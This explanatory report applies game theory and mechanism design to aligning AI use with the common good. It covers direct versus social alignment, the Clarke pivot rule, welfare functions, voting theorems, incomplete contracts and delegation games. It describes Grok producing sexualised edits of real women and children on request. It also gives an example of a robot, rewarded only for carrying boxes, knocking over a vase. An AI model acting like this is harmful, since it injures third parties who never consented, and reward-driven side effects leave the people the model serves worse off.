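# Incentives for using AI for the common good: game theory and mechanism design for people, companies and institutions

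## Serving the user and serving everyone: levels of alignment and the basic tools

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on someone's behalf, such as a person who asks a chatbot for a picture, a company that uses a model to rank job applicants, or a government that buys software to watch a border. Alignment is the task of getting such a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, and much of the research concerns one system and the party giving it orders. That party's incentives are a separate subject. They matter because even a perfectly obedient system can leave society worse off if its use harms people who had no say. Two fields study such situations. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design starts from a desired result and works back to rules under which self-interested people would produce it.

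Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clear example. It has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions or have it edit pictures. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Users then flocked to the site, many of them to have Grok remove the clothing from women and children in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok was apparently granting large numbers of requests to edit pictures other people had posted, and anyone on X could see the results.

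It is uncertain how many people this harmed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its definition includes anyone in swimwear, and the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. That leaves doubt about how many of the images of adults were harmful, though not about those of children.

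### Aligned with whom

Grok gave the user what the request described. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls this kind of success direct alignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever harm it does to third parties. A system has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, which means weighing the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but acknowledge that these may be different parties, as they were with Grok. It is harder to say whether xAI got what it wanted. Musk was pitching Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, as Fortune observed, yet in January xAI and X limited the image tools to paying users and barred edits that put real people into revealing clothes.

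*Aligned with Whom?* uses two invented developers to distinguish failures of direct alignment from failures of social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, learns that it is driving political polarisation, and changes nothing. The model does what he wants, so the failure is social. In a later version of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the paper classes the same model with the same effects as a failure of direct alignment because he set the goal too narrowly. The classification depends on what the operator wants. Engineering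 can fix Mark's problem only in the second version, since in the first, better engineering would keep people on the network even longer.

Definitions of alignment often leave open whether a system that serves its user also serves everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned when it tries to do what its operator wants. But the operator may want something that hurts other people, as Korinek and Balwit point out.

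The distinction centres on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person or firm whose choice causes them. In this framework, an AI system creates an externality when it affects others who have not agreed to it and who receive no compensation. Surveillance and manipulative selling are harmful examples. A beneficial example is a research tool whose discoveries are worth far more to the world than to its developer. Social alignment does not require eliminating harmful externalities. A system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided that someone has weighed the losses against the benefits.

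It is harder to settle who decides what counts toward social welfare, because people disagree about what it is. Korinek and Balwit use a modest standard, which requires a system to respect the rankings of outcomes on which society generally agrees. They also consider an operator of perfect good will, who gives other people's welfare the same weight as their own. Such an operator would solve the problem alone, but only if they judged society's preferences correctly, and Korinek and Balwit consider an altruist who misjudges them a dictator.

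In their account, social misalignment arises either because operators break existing norms or because those norms do not cover a harm that new capabilities have made possible. The European response to Grok has had to deal with both. A new norm took effect on 2 December 2026, when an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new norm, arguing in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already contained a framework for systemic risks that should have helped to prevent the scandal.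 She treats the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether regulators can enforce the Act.

"Society" includes many parties with different aims. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, sort them into four levels. The individual level, which includes families, concerns what makes a life go well. The organisational level concerns what counts as success and how to measure it. The national level concerns a country's goals for AI, such as global power or the freedom of its citizens, and the global level concerns what humankind wants in common. The levels influence each other. For example, a company shapes what people see, and people can stop using its product or vote for a government that regulates it.

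Hou and Green's worked example is the moderation of social media. A company that lives on advertising ranks posts by "engagement" (likes, comments and shares) because engaged users stay longer and see more advertisements. Hou and Green argue that users then see mostly what they already agree with, and that the company's goal comes into conflict with the good of the individual, though they assert these effects without measuring them. The issue is still in dispute, and in November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed over a "rabbit hole effect", as Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The example also contains a conflict between a nation and the world. American law requires platforms to remove little beyond pirated and criminal material, so a company can obey the law at home while its service harms people in other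 countries who had no part in writing it. Their case is Myanmar, where attacks on minorities followed the spread of hatred online. They think that governing moderation at the global level is not feasible, and they claim only that their framework helps with diagnosis.

### Players, payoffs and a laboratory nobody builds

A list of levels can show where a conflict lies, but not how it will turn out. To predict the outcome, game theory reduces a situation to players (the people or organisations that choose), strategies (the options open to each) and payoffs (numbers that record how much each player likes each result). A payoff can include money, reputation or concern for others.

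Suppose three AI companies, A, B and C, are considering a joint laboratory that would test models for dangerous faults and publish its methods. The laboratory would cost $90 million. It is worth $60 million to A, $35 million to B and $20 million to C, for a total of $115 million, which is more than it costs. Someone proposes that each company pay $30 million and get its money back unless all three sign. If all three sign, A gains $30 million, B gains $5 million and C loses $10 million.

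C will not sign, because it can raise its payoff from −10 to 0 by withdrawing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, so three signatures are not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium of this game, the companies have no laboratory and each gets a payoff of zero.

Yet all three companies could do better with charges of 45, 30 and 15, which would leave them with gains of 15, 5 and 5. This change would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one player is better off and none is worse off. An equilibrium is an outcome where self-interested players will settle, but all of them may prefer a different outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

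C's refusal also creates an externality. It leaves A and B worse off by a combined 35, a loss that does not appear in C's own accounts. The laboratory's published methods are a public good because they help any company that reads them, whether or not it paid, and one company's reading does not use them up. Companies are therefore tempted to let others pay.

Imposing the charges of 45, 30 and 15 requires knowing what the laboratory is worth to each company, and only the companies know that. A company that expects its bill to rise with the value it states has an incentive to understate that value.

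### Changing the rules instead of the players

The classic example of a way out is dividing a cake between two children. The parent sets a rule that one child cuts and the other picks first, rather than telling the cutter to be fair and relying on that child's character. Under this rule, a cutter who divides the cake 70 to 30 gets 30, while an even cut secures 50, so even a greedy child cuts evenly. The parent doesn't need to make the children less greedy or find out who prefers icing to sponge, because the cutter makes two pieces they value equally and the chooser takes the one they like better. However, a cutter who knows that their sibling will do anything for the cherry can exploit the rule by putting it on the smaller piece and keeping the larger one.

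A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into outcomes and payments. The designer needs one because players have private information that the designer lacks, such as how much a company truly values the laboratory or how risky its newest model is. Designers usually impose two conditions.

The first is incentive compatibility: honest reporting, and doing what the rules ask, must be each player's best choice. If v is a company's true value and r is any other number it might report, then

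payoff from reporting v ≥ payoff from reporting r, for every r.

In the strict version, honesty is each player's best choice whatever the others report. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest. The other condition, the participation constraint, is that each player must do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

Requiring honest reports does not reduce the set of equilibrium outcomes that mechanisms can achieve, even though many working institutions, including some auctions, reward people for being less than truthful. This result is called the revelation principle. Whatever outcome a mechanism produces in equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking players for their private information directly, with honesty as an equilibrium.

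An auction shows why. Two companies submit sealed bids for a block of computing time, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each company knows its own value for the block, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value, so a company with a value of 80 bids 40. The auctioneer could instead ask for true values, promise to halve them, and run the same auction with the halved figures. If the company with a value of 80 reports 60, it is bidding 30, which it could have done in the old auction but didn't because 40 was better. The same is true of any other false report, so each company does best by reporting its true value if the other does too.

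Designers can therefore search only among honest mechanisms, because if none of them achieves a goal, no mechanism does. The argument assumes the auctioneer keeps the promise. A company that expects its report to be used against it next year is playing a longer game, in which its best choices are different. The honest mechanism may also have other equilibria in which the players lie.

### The Clarke pivot rule, worked through

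In 1971, the economist Edward Clarke published a mechanism that gets players to report honestly how much they value a shared project. Each player reports what the project is worth to it minus its fixed share of the cost, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. A player whose report changes the decision is called "pivotal". Only pivotal players pay an extra fee, equal to the amount by which the change hurts the others.

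With equal shares of 30, the three companies' net values are 30, 5 and −10. These values sum to 25, so the companies build the laboratory. To find the fees, we remove one company at a time and check what the other two would have decided.

| Company | Value | Net value after paying 30 | Net total of the other two | What the other two would decide | Fee | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
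| A | 60 | 30 | −5 | do not build | 5 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 5 | 20 | build | 0 | 5 |
| C | 20 | −10 | 35 | build | 0 | −10 |

Only A's vote changes the outcome. Without it, B and C would drop the project and get zero. A's vote makes the project go ahead, which leaves B and C with a combined loss of 5, so A pays a fee of 5 to bear the externality of its vote.

No company could gain by lying. A's fee depends on what B and C report, and A's own report affects only whether the laboratory is built. With any report of 5 or more, the laboratory is built and A pays 5. If A reports 4 to escape the fee, the project is cancelled and A loses its gain of 25. To stop the laboratory, C would have to report a value below −35. It would then be pivotal and pay a fee of 35 for what A and B lose, leaving it at −35 instead of −10.

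In general, let v be a company's true net value, R the total that the others report, and h what the others would get if they decided alone, which is the larger of R and zero. After the fee, the company's payoff is v + R − h if the project goes ahead and −h if it does not. The company cannot influence h, so it wants the project exactly when v + R is at least zero. If it reports v honestly, the mechanism approves the project under exactly that condition. Honest reporting is therefore its best choice whatever the others report, which is the strict version of incentive compatibility.

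The guarantee only covers companies that act alone. If B reports 11 instead of 5, B and C no longer appear to oppose the project, so A pays no fee and B loses nothing. A could reward B with a side payment, and the rule does not prevent such deals.

The organiser also cannot hand the 5 back to the companies. Suppose they split the fee equally, at about 1.67 each. B then gains from making A's fee as large as possible. If B reports −10, B and C appear to lose 20 from the project, so A's fee rises to 20 and B's third of it is 6.67. The laboratory still goes ahead, because 30 − 10 − 10 is positive, and B has made 5 by lying. C can do the same, and if both lie at once (B reporting −10 and C reporting −25, for instance), they block a project worth 25 to the group. Refunding only A fails too, because A would then pay nothing for overriding the others and could exaggerate freely. The money has to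 go to someone whose reports don't affect the outcome, such as a charity or the public treasury, so the three companies together keep 20 of the 25 that the laboratory creates.

Honesty is C's best choice inside the mechanism, but C still ends up 10 worse off than if it had never joined, so the participation constraint fails. If C walks away, A and B owe 45 each, and their net values are 15 and −10. The sum is still positive, so the project goes ahead, A pays a fee of 10, and B is left with −10. B then walks away too, and A will not spend 90 on something worth 60 to it. C can foresee all this and still prefer zero to −10. If the laboratory somehow survived without C and kept publishing its methods, C could use them for free.

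A government could solve this problem by compelling all three to take part. The problem is harder to solve when participation is voluntary. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, even a buyer and a seller with privately known values cannot have a trading rule that is efficient, incentive-compatible and voluntary without outside money.

Some AI researchers want to apply these tools to AI systems themselves. *Alignment as equilibrium design* takes the economist Gary Becker's "rational offender" model of how incentives keep people within the law and applies it to machines. Another proposal treats the fit between an AI system and the society around it as a problem of incentive compatibility and sketches three methods. The first trains a neural network to find good rules, with a penalty for whatever a participant could gain by misreporting.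 The second uses a contract to tie the AI system's reward to human benefit and to a running score of its past conduct. The third, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, influences the system by choosing what information to give it. The proposal contains formulas but no experiments, so it offers no evidence that any of these methods would work with real models or people. It also notes that the usual assumption of a rational player pursuing its own payoff may not fit AI agents. That assumption is more plausible for the companies that build them, which have owners to satisfy and know more about their models than any outsider does.

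## What "the common good" can mean as a goal for incentives

The goal built into the Clarke pivot rule was to build the laboratory if the companies' net values summed to zero or more. That goal suited three companies that measured everything in dollars. A government that writes rules for AI affects people who want different things, so it has to decide how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss before it can design incentives. Economists express this decision as a social welfare function, a formula that ranks possible outcomes based on the well-being of everyone concerned.

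### Three formulas and three choices

Suppose a government is choosing a policy on AI in offices. It can leave firms free to automate, restrict automation so that everyone gains equally, or let firms automate but charge them a levy to fund retraining. The payoffs below are how much each of two equal-sized groups would gain compared with today.

| Policy | Managers | Clerks | Sum | Minimum | Product |
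|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free automation | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Restriction | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Levy | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 32 |

The utilitarian sum adds the gains, u₁ + u₂, and is highest under free automation, even though nearly all of the gain goes to managers. The Rawlsian minimum, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the gain of the group that gains least, min(u₁, u₂), and is highest under restriction. The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the gains, u₁ × u₂, and is highest under the levy. Moving from restriction to the levy raises the managers' gain by 60% and cuts the clerks' by 20%, so the product rises, because 1.6 × 0.8 is more than 1. Moving from the levy to free automation would raise the managers' gain by another 50% but cut the clerks' by 75%, so the product would fall.

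None of these policies is a Pareto improvement on another, so Korinek and Balwit's modest standard, which respects the rankings on which society generally agrees, can't choose between them. Leaving the matter to the market is also a choice of formula. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that even a perfect market maximises a welfare function that gives low weight to people who start with little. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, similarly worry that a chatbot developer who insists on Pareto efficiency may go on serving a minority badly, because helping it would make the model slightly worse for the majority. They suggest training models on the minimum or the Nash product instead.

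All three formulas need more information than they seem to. Measuring the clerks' gains in units a tenth as large makes every number in their column ten times bigger. Restriction then has the highest sum and free automation the highest minimum, while the levy still has the highest product. But the product depends on the starting point. Measuring the managers' gains from a point 10 lower would change the products to 22, 75 and 72, and restriction would win. So anyone using the sum or the minimum has to decide whether a gain of 4 means the same for a clerk as for a manager, and anyone using the product has to decide which starting point is fair.

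### What the voting theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's had no meaning, so he asked what a society could do with rankings alone. A puzzle from 1785, due to the Marquis de Condorcet, shows the difficulty. Three officials rank three rules for police use of facial recognition, from best to worst:

- Official 1: ban it, require a warrant, allow it
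- Official 2: require a warrant, allow it, ban it
- Official 3: allow it, ban it, require a warrant

Two of the three officials prefer a ban to a warrant, two prefer a warrant to free use, and two prefer free use to a ban. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy the government adopts, most of the officials would prefer another.

Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a method for turning individual rankings into a social one:

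- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

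With more than two options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five.

The Borda count, which awards points by rank, always produces a ranking but violates independence. With annual audits as a fourth option, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Two officials rank the options ban, warrant, audit, allow, and a colleague ranks them warrant, ban, audit, allow. The ban wins with 8 points to the warrant's 7. If the colleague moves the ban to last place, it falls to 6 points and the warrant wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

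The colleague has also gained by lying. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter dictates the winner or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition, and it doesn't show that lying will be common, since a liar has to guess how the others will vote.

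Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) argues from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can train AI in this way while treating each rater equally. But the Borda count treats every rater equally and gives up independence instead. Arrow himself regarded his conditions as value judgements that are not always appropriate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, so asking for a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem.

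Relaxing the assumptions helps. With two options, majority rule works well. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that it is the only rule that handles every pattern of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds when voters change their minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. With more options, majorities don't cycle if everyone places the options on one scale from strict to lax and likes them less the further they are from a personal ideal. Official 3 doesn't fit this pattern, because they rank both extremes above the middle. Drawing one ballot at random removes the reason to lie but leaves policy to chance. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to the pivot rule, because that rule uses payments and assumes that every company values money in the same straightforward way, which restricts the preferences it has to handle.

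Arrow's theorem also no longer applies if the government has numbers like those in the office example, because they contain information that rankings leave out. The economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings alone provide too little information for social decisions. But people can exaggerate their numbers, and a broader theorem of Gibbard's covers ballots with scores as well as rankings.

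Sen found a further conflict, between letting people decide private matters for themselves and respecting preferences that everyone shares. Suppose Anna and Ben have one subscription to a companion chatbot that only one of them can use. Anna would prefer that nobody use it, but would rather use it herself than leave it to Ben, who is impressionable. Ben would most like Anna to use it, but would rather use it himself than have nobody use it. If each decides about their own use, "nobody" ranks above "Anna", and "Ben" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer Anna using it to Ben using it, so "Anna" ranks above "Ben" and the ranking is a cycle. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* describes this result as even more serious for AI training than Arrow's. However, the conflict arises because Anna and Ben both have preferences about the other's private life, and a society may decide not to count those.

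In public decisions about AI, no formula can derive the will of the people from their rankings unless somebody chooses which of the theorems' conditions to give up. The theorems don't show that all methods are equally bad, or that democratic control of AI is impossible.

### Are preferences the right thing to count?

All of these methods take people's preferences as they come. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that this is a mistake. Their name for the goal of aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time is full-stack alignment, and their argument against preferences has four steps:

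1. Standard designs for markets, voting systems and AI training represent a person by a utility function or an ordering of outcomes. They treat it as given, and it contains no reasons.
2. What people choose reflects addiction, social pressure, fads and other people's manipulation as well as what they value.
3. An ordering looks the same whichever of these produced it. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure.
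4. An institution that satisfies such orderings can therefore do its job perfectly and still optimise the wrong thing.

The main example is a social network. A user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation system records as engagement, the company reports as daily active users, and the market values as quarterly revenue. Each stage loses information about what the user wanted.

The first step fairly describes the theory, including the mechanisms in this report so far, where each company simply has a value v. The second is hard to deny. But unstable preferences don't by themselves show that an institution should target something else. There also has to be a better target underlying those preferences, and a way to find it.

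Edelman and his co-authors propose "thick models of value", structured representations that include why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms. Such a model restricts what can count as a value without determining which values are right, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed without determining what people say. A designer might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, require that a norm be part of a community's actual practice, check whether a value holds up across many situations, or ask whether it corrects an error in an earlier value.

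The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, rather than recording a vote or a slogan. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph to find the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but weaker evidence that the interviews found values they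 already held, because the interviewer may have steered their answers. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

An economist can agree that people click on things they regret and still reject thick models as the remedy. Economics already has partial corrections, such as ignoring choices that people make under addiction. The full-stack group objects that each correction depends on an outside judgement about what counts as addiction or as full information. The objection is correct, but it applies to thick models too. One version would exclude "acquiring wealth" as a mere means, and somebody has to decide whether that is right for a person who sees providing for relatives as the point of their life.

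The economist's larger worry is that officials gain power when they don't have to count preferences. Counting limits what they can do, because they have to record what people want even when they consider it foolish. Arrow said his conditions expressed "citizens' sovereignty", and he thought one could dispute the Pareto condition only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Suppose a ministry finds that most citizens oppose facial recognition. If it must count preferences, it has to count that opposition against the technology, but if it may look for deeper values, it can classify the opposition as a passing panic and report that people really value safety. Officials' own interests make this more tempting.

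Edelman and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that an assistant that infers a user's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto the user, and they want models of value that people can inspect and contest. Yet in its announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the group imagines AI-powered representatives that negotiate in real time based on their constituents' "core values". If a constituent disagrees with such a representative, either a vote can overrule it, in which case preferences still decide the outcome, or there is no way to overrule it.

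The paper also makes a safer proposal, in which intermediaries bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay an AI company according to how much it improves their lives by the consumers' own standards. An intermediary has less discretion if consumers can leave when it misjudges them. It would still need a measure of a good life that companies cannot manipulate, which the paper lists as an open question. The paper's criticism of engagement as a goal is therefore much stronger than its case for any particular replacement.

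### Rules with gaps

Even a government that had settled on a goal would have to write it into rules, and rules can't cover every situation. Economists call an agreement a complete contract if it specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts are almost always incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee every event, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect a court to have better information later.

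Gaps in a contract do less damage than one might expect because law, the market and social norms fill them. Suppose a worker is paid only for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it because a court might make them pay for the breakage, other employers might refuse to hire them, and they would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries faces none of these consequences, so it knocks the vase over.

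Stańczak and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They treat the reward a model receives in training as an incomplete contract and propose filling its gaps with social norms, welfare economics and legal or constitutional principles. Their position paper deliberately leaves out technical details, so it doesn't show how well this would work. They also warn against taking the comparison too literally, because thinking only about how to complete the contract distracts from who wrote it. They want the people affected to help decide what models optimise.

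An AI company's position is more like the worker's than the robot's, because its managers can understand a law's purpose and it has to answer to customers and courts. That is a reason to give it some general duties as well as precise ones. In the European argument over Grok, which was partly about this, Vergnolle relied on an existing duty to deal with systemic risks, while the EU added a specific ban. Someone must have the authority to decide what general duties mean. The economics of incomplete contracts suggests giving control to the party whose decisions matter most for the joint result when the contract doesn't specify what to do. But an AI company's profit leaves out harm to third parties, so a court or regulator usually has to make the final decision on public questions.

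Precise incentives can also make the gaps worse. Paying teachers based on their students' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a regulator that rewards AI companies only for passing a safety test should expect them to put less effort into preventing dangers the test misses.

### Agreeing only on what to avoid

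Many mechanisms don't need a complete theory of the common good. A government that fines a company whose chatbot leaks medical records needs agreement that leaks are bad, but it doesn't have to choose between the sum, the minimum and the product. If everyone ranks an outcome last, majority voting and the Borda count also rank it last, so Arrow's theorem is no obstacle to a rule against it. The EU's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material rests on this kind of agreement.

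Such agreement is often narrower than it looks. People who all regard leaks as harmful may disagree about how much convenience to give up to prevent one, yet a fine for leaks has to be set at a specific amount. People can also agree on the wording of a goal but disagree about what it means. Stańczak and colleagues point out that even "no harmful bias" is underspecified, since what "harmful" and "bias" mean depends on the context.

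The girl who asks a chatbot about abortion is a harder case. One group believes that telling her where to find a clinic helps to end a life, while another believes that withholding the information harms her. Enforcing a fine for "harmful advice" would mean taking a side. A company unsure which side a court would take might block the subject altogether, but that isn't neutral, because withholding the information is what the second group objects to.

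People who disagree about the harm may still agree on who should decide and how to appeal. In the moral graph study, 89% of participants considered the process fair, which is somewhat encouraging, though they were judging a study and not a law they would have to obey. Both groups might also support a fine for chatbots that invent medical facts, but that would not settle what to tell the girl.

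## When AI that serves each person leaves people worse off together

Many of Grok's users harmed strangers, but AI systems can also harm the people who use them, even when each system does exactly what its user wants. The best-studied example is the self-driving car. Suppose a car must either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger. A car designed to minimise deaths would swerve, while one designed to protect its passenger would drive on. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans which kind of car was right and which they would buy.

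They ran six online surveys, with between 182 and 451 participants each. In one, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, though in another only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved a single pedestrian. Participants still approved when they imagined a family member beside them in the car, but they were reluctant to buy a car programmed this way. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

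This is a social dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another available one. In an imaginary town of a million people, everyone both drives and walks, and ten such crashes happen each year. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of death from these crashes, per million.

| Resident's own car | Everyone else's car is protective | Everyone else's car minimises deaths |
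|---|---|---|
| Protective | 100 | 0 |
| Minimises deaths | 110 | 10 |

A protective car lowers its owner's risk by 10, whatever the neighbours drive. If everyone therefore buys one, everyone's risk is 100, when it could have been 10. This is an externality, because each owner becomes safer by putting pedestrians in more danger.

A government could require all cars to minimise deaths, but the participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors conclude that the rule might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. If self-driving cars prevented 900 deaths a year and the rule prevented one more each year, it would take 900 years to make up for a one-year delay.

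Later work supports the moral part of this finding better than the part about buying. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found that people driving a virtual car mostly spared the larger group, but a driving simulator doesn't show what people would buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. The gap between 59 and 21 comes from survey answers about cars people couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues did not expect it to be permanent. The gap also matters less to someone who hails a driverless taxi, since the fleet's operator has already chosen the crash rule.

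### Two loyal cars on one road

Self-driving cars also get in each other's way on ordinary journeys. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study what happens when several users each delegate their decisions to an AI agent and the agents interact. In their example, two cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road.

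| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the coast | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and their payoffs total 6. If they split up, the total would be 8, and they would average 4 each by taking turns on the motorway.

In the original example, the first passenger prefers the coast, so the first car is serving its passenger badly. With both cars on the motorway, the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car took the coast, they would get 4 and 6, and neither car would have a reason to change, so better alignment would solve the whole problem. But if both passengers wanted exactly what the table shows, their cars would be perfectly aligned with them and would still drive into the jam.

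Three properties determine how well the users fare:

- **Alignment** measures how closely an agent's preferences match its user's. Sourbut and his co-authors first put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because doubling every number or adding 10 to it doesn't change what anyone prefers. If d is the remaining distance between them, alignment is 1 − d/2. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The car that ignores its passenger's taste for the coast scores 1/3.
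- **Cooperation** measures how much of the avoidable loss the agents avoid. For agents that make no mistakes of their own, it is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total that they close. Here the gap runs from 6 to 8, so the jam scores 0 and taking turns scores 1.
- **Calibration** concerns whether the agents, when they cooperate, give each user the right weight.

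Calibration is the least obvious of these. It is perfect when the ratio of the user's payoffs to the agent's recorded numbers is the same for every pair of user and agent. Suppose the first passenger is late for a flight, which doubles her payoffs to 12 for an empty motorway, 6 for the jam and 4 for an empty coast road. She should have the motorway, for a total of 12 + 2 = 14. Her car records her payoffs unchanged, but the second car records its passenger's at four times their size, as 24 for the motorway and 8 for the coast, so the ratios are 1 and 1/4. Two cars that cooperate to maximise the sum of their recorded numbers will compare 12 + 8 with 4 + 24 and send her to the coast. The passengers then get only 4 + 6 = 10, even though each car ranks the roads as its passenger does, the cars cooperate perfectly and no Pareto improvement is possible.

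Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how much users can lose. In outline,

users' loss ≤ misalignment + agents' own mistakes + failed cooperation + miscalibration.

They also prove that perfect alignment alone guarantees very little. In one prisoner's dilemma covered by their proof, two users could each get a payoff of 0.95, but their loyal and competent agents leave them with 0.05 each. In simulations of small random games, users' average welfare rose with alignment and with the agents' skill, and alignment mattered more. Applying the measures to real products would be hard, because nobody observes users' payoffs directly and the agents' skill proved much harder than alignment to estimate from data. The model also assumes that each user has exactly one agent and never acts directly. Its main lesson, which doesn't depend on those details, is that a company can test whether each assistant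 serves its own user, find nothing wrong, and still release a product that makes its users worse off together.

### When everyone can write a good letter

An AI system that writes application letters helps the applicant who uses it, but it also changes what employers can learn from everyone's letters. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something hidden about people because it takes more effort for some than for others. Suppose a tailored letter takes $10 worth of effort from a strong applicant and $40 worth from a weak one, and being seen as strong by the employer is worth $30 to either. Strong applicants gain $20 by writing the letter and weak applicants would lose $10, so only strong applicants write it and the employer can tell the two apart.

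Now a chatbot cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everybody. All applicants send one, so they all look average to the employer, which is worth $15 to each if half of them are strong. A strong applicant's gain falls from $20 to $14, while a weak applicant's rises from nothing to $14. A strong applicant can't avoid this loss by giving up the chatbot and sending a standard letter, because the employer would assume the applicant was weak.

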